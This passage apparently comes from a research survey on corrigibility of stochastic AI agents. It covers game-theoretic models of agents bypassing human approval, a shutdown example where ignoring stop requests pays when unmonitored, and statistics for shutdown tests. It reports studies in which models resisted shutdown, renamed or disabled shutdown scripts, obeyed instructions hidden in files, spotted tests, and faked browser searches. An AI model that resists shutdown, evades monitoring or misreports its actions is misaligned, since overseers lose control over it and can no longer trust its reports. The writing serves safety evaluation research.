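If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still approves only on version 2.0, but can now infer from a request for approval that the code is modern.

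Suppose the assistant waits with probability q when it has legacy code. The human's best response stays the same, and the average payoff is (7 − 3q)/4, which falls as q rises.

The paper's general proof starts with any pair of stochastic policies and replaces one player's policy with a deterministic best response to the other's. This can't lower that player's payoff, and because the players share a payoff, it can't lower the other's either. Doing the same for the other player gives a deterministic pair at least as good as the original.

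So in this game, the assistant bypasses the human by design. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, at least one optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait. Partial improvements in what the human knows or what the assistant can communicate can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always waits when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the assistant runs one of its two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the human gets fewer chances to stop the assistant. In other examples, letting the assistant send one more kind of message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

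### Several agents

Randomizing can become part of an equilibrium when agents' payoffs differ and neither sees the other's choice in time. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each system can act, wait for its own government's approval or switch off. Leaving out the option of switching off, which always pays 0, one system's payoffs are:

| | Other system acts | Other system waits |
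|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 |

If the other system is off, waiting yields 5 and acting yields 4, so each system would defer on its own. Together they have two deterministic equilibria. In one both wait, and in the other both act. Agrawal and colleagues call the pair incorrigible because of the equilibrium in which both act.

The game also has an equilibrium in random strategies, which they don't discuss. If the other system acts with probability p, the expected value of acting is 4 − p and that of waiting is 6 − 4p. These are equal at p = 2/3. When both systems act with that probability, neither can gain by changing its own strategy, and both wait only one time in nine.

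Their definition of group corrigibility covers only deterministic equilibria. In each one, waiting must be at least as good for every agent as its other options. Extending that requirement to random strategies wouldn't work, because waiting and acting are equally good in the random equilibrium. That equilibrium would pass even though each system bypasses its government two thirds of the time. A definition for stochastic agents would have to limit how often they act without approval.

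Raising the payoff for deference can also make systems defer less. If the payoff for mutual waiting rises from 6 to 7, the probability that each system acts in the random equilibrium rises from 2/3 to 3/4. In that equilibrium, each system's probability of acting must leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting, so when waiting becomes more attractive, each must act more often.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) finds a similar effect in a model of two robots that can each ask a human for supervision. The robots are unsure whether their interests conflict. Each combination of beliefs and human error rates that the paper maps has a single equilibrium, which may involve random choices. In parts of the map, a robot asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less rational, so how often robots ask is a poor measure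 of how useful the supervision is.

Agrawal and colleagues identify a case where both agents still defer. If the value of both agents acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone, and each agent alone would strictly prefer to wait, then waiting is strictly best whatever the other does, so there are no random equilibria either. But this result can fail if the joint value differs even slightly from the sum. Suppose an agent's belief about the value of its own action has mean 0.4 and variance 1, and β is 1. Alone it waits, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 on average when the other agent acts, and it no longer waits.

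They also report ranges of beliefs for which the agents can be in equilibrium only by randomizing. This can happen only if the agents differ in their payoffs or beliefs. If they shared both, the best joint choice would always be an equilibrium.

### Policies that others can predict

Another player's choice can depend on the agent's policy even when that player moves first. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the classic case, Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

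Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor knows p but can't foresee the draw, so it fills the box with probability p. The agent's average winnings are

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1. Yet for any fixed p, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. An agent that learns the value of each action from experience therefore learns to take both, and ends up with $1,000.

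Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study such learners in general. They call a policy ratifiable if it takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Agents that learn the values of actions can converge only to ratifiable policies. In Newcomb's problem, this rules out taking only the opaque box, even though that is the most profitable policy.

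A made-up shutdown example shows why the ratifiable policy may be random. Operators estimate how likely an agent is to ignore a stop request, and monitor it with that probability. Obeying is worth 5 to the agent. Ignoring the request is worth 8 if nobody is monitoring and 0 if somebody is. If the agent obeys with probability p, ignoring the request is worth 8p on average.

- If it always obeys, nobody monitors it, and ignoring would be worth 8.
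- If it always ignores requests, somebody always monitors it, and obeying would be better.
- If it obeys with probability 5/8, both actions are worth 5.

Only the last policy is ratifiable. The agent's best policy is instead to obey with probability 13/16, which would average about 5.28. But ignoring a request would then be worth 6.5, so a learner would start to ignore requests more often.

A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate can't hold its odds at 5/8 either. It alternates between obeying until the monitoring lapses and ignoring requests until the monitoring returns. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases a learner normally can't converge to one, and so can't converge at all. A guarantee about the policy that training converges to doesn't apply in such cases.

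The operators could avoid the problem by predicting the agent's random draw as well as the odds. If they have the agent's weights and the seed of its random number generator, they can compute each decision in advance and monitor exactly when the agent would ignore a request. Ignoring a request is then always worth 0, and the agent learns to obey. In the decision markets described earlier, by contrast, the designer had to hide the random draw from the expert.

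### Agents that simulate one another

Operators might predict an agent by running a copy of it. If the agent also predicts the operators by running a copy of their monitoring program, each simulation contains another, so neither finishes. Demski and Garrabrant observe that Newcomb-like problems are difficult for almost the same reason that it is difficult for an agent to reason about itself, since both involve prediction.

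A reflective oracle is a theoretical device for avoiding the endless loop. It answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than x?", and the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above x and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly x, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose the agent in the monitoring example asks whether its own probability of obeying is greater than 5/8. If the answer is yes, the operators are trusting enough for ignoring to pay, so it ignores the request. If the answer is no, it obeys. No fixed answer is consistent:

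- If the oracle always answers yes, the agent never obeys, so the answer should have been no.
- If it always answers no, the agent always obeys, so the answer should have been yes.
- If it answers yes with probability 3/8, the agent obeys with probability exactly 5/8, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, who introduced reflective oracles in 2015, proved that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all such programs. They also showed that agents which use one to choose their best responses to each other play an equilibrium of the game. The agent's rule is deterministic, and all the chance comes from the oracle. A guarantee that assumes fixed answers to questions about other agents can therefore fail even if the agent has no random number generator. No computer can implement such an oracle exactly, so real agents would have to approximate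 it.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent that forgets may need to randomize even when it is alone. The standard example is Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver (1997). A road has two exits that look identical, and at either one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

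A deterministic driver must do the same thing at both exits. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the average is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. To achieve this, the driver has to randomize separately at each exit. A single draw at the start, as in a mixed policy, would average the two deterministic plans and earn at most 1. Kuhn's theorem doesn't apply because the driver lacks perfect recall. DReST training relies on the same kind of forgetting.

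Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that the driver may want to change plan on the road. Under the best plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so on arriving at an exit the driver might think it is the first with probability 3/5. If the driver now picks a new p for this exit and any later one, the best choice seems to be 1/3, even though that choice had an expected payoff of only 1 at the start.

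One reply, from Aumann, Hart and Perry, is that the driver controls only the present decision and should take the choice at the other exit as given. Leaving now is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and continuing is also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. An agent's behaviour can thus depend on how it reasons about its own forgotten choices, and checking only the plan made at the start doesn't settle how it will behave.

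The same numbers could apply to an AI agent that keeps no memory between sessions and has two identical-looking points at which to stop and hand over its work. Stopping at the first wastes the work, and stopping at the second delivers it. The best deterministic policy for this agent never stops, and the best stochastic policy has a 5/9 probability of stopping at one point or the other. If the agent can record that it has passed the first point, it can continue once and stop at the second every time. This earns 4 with no randomness, much more than either of the other policies.

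## Testing a language model that is sampled

A language model's sampler draws each token at random, whether or not this helps the model achieve anything. It applies the softmax rule from the section on ties to the network's token scores, so each token's probability is proportional to exp(score/temperature). An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite reply, whose probability is a product of token probabilities. Some possible replies to a shutdown request continue the task, so a model that can stop only by writing certain words can't meet Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, which requires shutdown with probability 1. Training can make refusals very rare, but it can't make their probability zero while the gaps between token scores are finite. At temperature 1, a token whose score is 20 below the best one has a probability of at most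 about two in a billion.

### Cutting off the tail

Greedy decoding, which is what temperature 0 normally means, always takes the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw but not necessarily refusals to stop. Suppose after a request to stop, the token "stop" has probability 0.4, and six different ways of carrying on have probability 0.1 each. A greedy model always stops, while a sampled one carries on 60 per cent of the time. If instead one way of carrying on has probability 0.4 and six ways of stopping have 0.1 each, the greedy model never stops.

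A greedy test can therefore say little about a sampled deployment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
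|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Truncation is a compromise between greedy decoding and plain sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep and give every other token probability zero. With p = 0.95, top-p sampling removes a "continue" token with probability 0.04 if "stop" has 0.96, but keeps one with probability 0.06 if "stop" has 0.94. Truncation therefore guarantees obedience only in contexts where it removes every way of refusing, and a developer can't check every context. It also works on single tokens, so it may not remove a refusal that begins with an ordinary word.

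The third remedy is to take the decision away from the model. An ordinary program outside the model can check that a request comes from an authorized operator and then end the process. If the program works and the model can't interfere with it, the process stops regardless of which tokens are sampled. But the program stops only the processes it controls, not a subagent running elsewhere. It also doesn't keep the human informed or make stopping harmless, so vigilance and caution still depend on the model. And if the agent has permission to edit the shutdown program, sampling is a problem again, because the model has a positive probability of writing a command that disables the program.

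### Temperature 0 is not fully reproducible

Even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to limited numerical precision. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software orders the additions according to the shape of the computation, and that the resulting tiny differences can change which token ranks first when the top two nearly tie.

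The shape changes because servers process several users' requests in one batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an argument by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab that this is the main source of the variation users see. The computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the batch a request lands in depends on other people's traffic, which the user doesn't control, so the variation is effectively random to the user.

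*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that batching can change a model's output even under greedy decoding. Qwen3-8B received one fixed prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, its answer differed from the answer it gave when the prompt was run alone, starting at token 58. In the other three batches, which were larger, the answers matched. The test used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

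Engineers can remove the effect, but the system loses speed. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines whose results don't depend on the batch and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5 per cent. Another project, LLM-42, checks outputs and redoes them where necessary, so the overhead falls mainly on the traffic that needs reproducible answers.

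In a shutdown test, the risky cases are those where stopping and continuing have nearly equal scores. A greedy model that stops in a quiet test environment might continue on a busy server, because different batching can slightly change the scores. Batching also complicates the replays described in the section on where randomness enters, since saved noise reproduces a run only if the network computes the same scores. Reproducible behavior isn't evidence that a model obeys shutdown commands, since it could refuse the same way every time.

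### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model stops in all of n independent test runs. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the p at which that probability falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
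| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A model that ignores three requests in a hundred could still pass a hundred runs without a failure. A single failure in those runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 per cent. The approximate obedience bound is −eL, so if e is 0.03 and the possible loss L is 10,000, the floor is −300.

Small failure rates also add up over many steps. As in the quantilizer example, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per step means a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent steps. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent requires a rate of about one in a million per step, and confirming such a rate would take about 3 million runs without a failure. Direct testing therefore becomes impractical well before it can confirm the reliability that a long-running agent needs.

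Both calculations assume independence, which can fail in the test and in deployment.

Repeated runs of a test may share the factor that decides the outcome. Suppose a developer runs ten prompts ten times each, and the model's response depends entirely on the prompt. The developer then has ten observations rather than a hundred, so the upper bound is 26 per cent instead of 3 per cent. Reusing one random seed for every run of a prompt has a similar effect.

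In deployment, an agent that has once decided to ignore a request may keep ignoring it, because its earlier reasoning stays in its context. In the extreme case, it behaves like the mixed policy in the background section. If one agent in 10,000 fails at every step and the others never fail, the chance that a given agent ever fails is 1 in 10,000. If failures were instead independent at the same average rate, the chance over 10,000 steps would be 63 per cent. Whether or not failures are independent, the chance of at least one is at most the number of steps times the average failure rate per step. For 10,000 steps at an average rate of one in a million, that upper bound is 1 per cent.

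### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

An overall failure rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts, a problem discussed in the section on approximate guarantees. A rate of 10 per cent can mean that every prompt fails one time in ten, or that one prompt in ten always fails. Sampling each prompt once can't distinguish the two cases.

Drawing two independent samples per prompt can distinguish a model that fails occasionally on every prompt from one that always fails on some prompts. Let p(x) be the failure probability on prompt x. The share of prompts that fail on both draws estimates the average of p(x)². For a model with a 10% overall failure rate, that average is 0.01 if every prompt fails a tenth of the time, and 0.1 if a tenth of prompts always fail and the rest never fail. Real models with that failure rate will usually fall between these two values.

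Small changes of wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of their harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rephrasing raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19. A developer who tested only the original wording, even 10,000 times, would probably have seen no harmful answers.

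A model's accuracy on a single try can overstate how consistently it answers easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. At 97 per cent accuracy, four independent answers would all be right 89 per cent of the time, and sixteen would all be right 61 per cent of the time. The size of the drop therefore depends on how many answers must be right and how much the errors cluster. The consistency score also combines variation between answers to the same prompt with variation between prompts. The questions don't concern shutdown, but complying with a shutdown request is also an easy task that a model must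 get right every time.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Since direct testing runs out so quickly, researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

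1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The total risk across many queries can be high even when no single query is dangerous. Testing can't easily measure this risk because a large deployment will include worse queries than any in the test set.

Jones and colleagues found that the worst queries get worse in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, so that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by the same factor. They fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it. Here is a made-up example with a factor of two thirds:

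| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query in that many |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure from the worst of them, but the trend in the probabilities would already show the danger.

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts at misuse, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also tested self-preservation by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down, under many different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Across these questions and similar ones about seeking power and copying itself elsewhere, their forecasts of the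 highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average.

For one of their measures, Jones and colleagues count a system prompt as inducing the behaviour only if the misaligned answer has a probability above 0.5. This threshold suits a greedy model, which always picks an answer that probable. But if a model had a 1 per cent chance of choosing the misaligned answer and was sampled once under each of 100,000 system prompts, it would choose that answer about 1,000 times, and the measure would count none of the prompts.

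The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. A curve fitted to only ten data points is also fragile. Jones and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and they note that measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In most of their misuse experiments, they used a substitute that takes less compute, such as the probability of one particular harmful sentence.

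Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten and the original one time in 10,000. Of 500 samples, about 50 are harmful, and each has a weight of about 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would probably have found no harmful answers in 500 tries. The method needs access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that the method depends on finding some examples of the failure first. When it works, its estimates can be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *Estimating Rare Events in Language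 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also suggests this use for its own method.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the other kind of variation, which comes from the choice of prompt. They decode greedily, so there is no other source of chance. Their method finds, for example, the worst tenth of prompts, searches near those for the worst tenth again, and so on. Multiplying the fractions gives a probability, and as few as 200 queries can be enough. This probability holds only for an artificial distribution of prompts, and they say it doesn't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment. So far they have applied the method to overlong and repetitive answers, not to refusals to stop when told to.

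In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with the rates seen after release. The researchers took conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a habit of using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. More samples wouldn't have fixed that error, because it arose mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one. The researchers also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. If conversations are independent, the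 chance of seeing it is about 10 per cent.

### Shutdown tests on current models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the most comprehensive of the early tests, which Thorstad reviews. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

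Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that it applied even if shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the model was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". All these figures come from one task. Grok 4's rate of 72 per cent under one instruction mostly reflects variation between runs of the same prompt, while the fall from 72 to 2 per cent is variation between prompts.

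Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes with each prompt. They counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately, which is stricter than counting only successful sabotage as noncompliance.

| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
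| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the way to do it is to keep asking for the next problem | 100% |

Under the second instruction, the same starting prompt led to compliance in some episodes and failure in others. In some failures the model only looked around the file system, and in others it tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. Under the third instruction, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every episode, with 500 episodes each. Compliance stayed at 100 per cent when the prompt added that a newer model would replace the one being tested.

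By the arithmetic above, 1,000 clean episodes put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent, and 500 put it below 0.6 per cent. This is strong evidence about that wording in that environment, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda think resistance might reappear in a modified environment or with enough samples. They didn't test Grok 4, the model that had shown the most resistance.

They conclude that the models were confused about priorities and that the test gives little evidence of a survival drive. A commenter objected that the models had still worked out that avoiding shutdown helps them finish a task, and that an explicit instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. The dispute affects how far the measured rates generalize. If the objection is right, developers should expect resistance wherever they forget to include the instruction.

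*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) covers many more situations. It inserts a shutdown request partway through a recording of an agent at work and tests what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Seven models were tested on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The table shows how often each model failed to comply. The last column comes from a smaller set of 300 tests per model, in which the model could not check who had sent the request.

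| Model | Coding problems (SWE-bench Verified) | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) | Real developer sessions (SWE-chat) | Command-line tasks, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
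| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

Biyani and colleagues requested temperature 1 for the first two collections and set no common temperature for the developer sessions. They drew roughly one response for each combination of task, wording and position, so the rates can't show whether Qwen ignores 11.7 per cent of requests in every situation or all requests in some situations. Other results suggest the situation matters a good deal. On command-line tasks, Qwen ignored 21.6 per cent of requests near the start of a recording and 2.9 per cent of those near the end. In the developer sessions, it ignored 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop, three times its overall rate.

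Results with zero failures need care for the same reason. Each model gave about 3,000 responses in the developer sessions, and 3,000 independent successes would put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But the responses come from only 50 sessions, and if all the responses in a session had the same outcome, the bound would be 5.8 per cent. Biyani and colleagues resample whole tasks to compute their intervals, which accounts for this clustering, and they warn that an interval that shrinks to zero does not show that the risk is zero.

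The measured failure rate also depends on how failures are counted. On the two benchmarks, most models that failed to comply issued the next command without openly refusing, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them. Some carried on even after the signature check confirmed that the request was genuine. The scoring also dropped 2.4 per cent of the command-line responses because of formatting errors, which is more than the failure rate of four of the models.

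Models can also be too obedient. Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorized shutdown requests in files and data that the agents read, without a signature check. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 requests, Grok for 15, and Qwen for none. A model can therefore score well on compliance partly because it obeys anyone.

These tests measure only how a model responds to a request it has received. An agent that talked its operator out of ever asking would get a perfect score, so the tests measure obedience but not vigilance. A "terminate" message also doesn't prove that a process has ended. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and larger samples don't fix this. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional evaluations as tests. Recorded developer sessions are a good alternative because they are harder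 to recognize as tests.

### What a test report must state

- **The system:** the exact model version, the temperature and any top-k or top-p limit, the instructions, and whether deployment uses the same settings and server software.
- **The sample:** how many different prompts, how many fresh draws for each, and the failure rate by prompt as well as overall.
- **The scoring:** what counts as a failure, including delays and silent continuation, and how many responses the scorers discarded.
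- **The uncertainty:** an upper bound even when there were no failures, calculated from the number of independent tasks or prompts.
- **The exposure:** how many requests or steps the developer expects in deployment, and what the accumulated risk assumes about dependence between them.
- **The mechanism:** whether the model or an outside program carries out the shutdown, what it actually stops, how it checks who is asking, and whether the agent can tamper with it.
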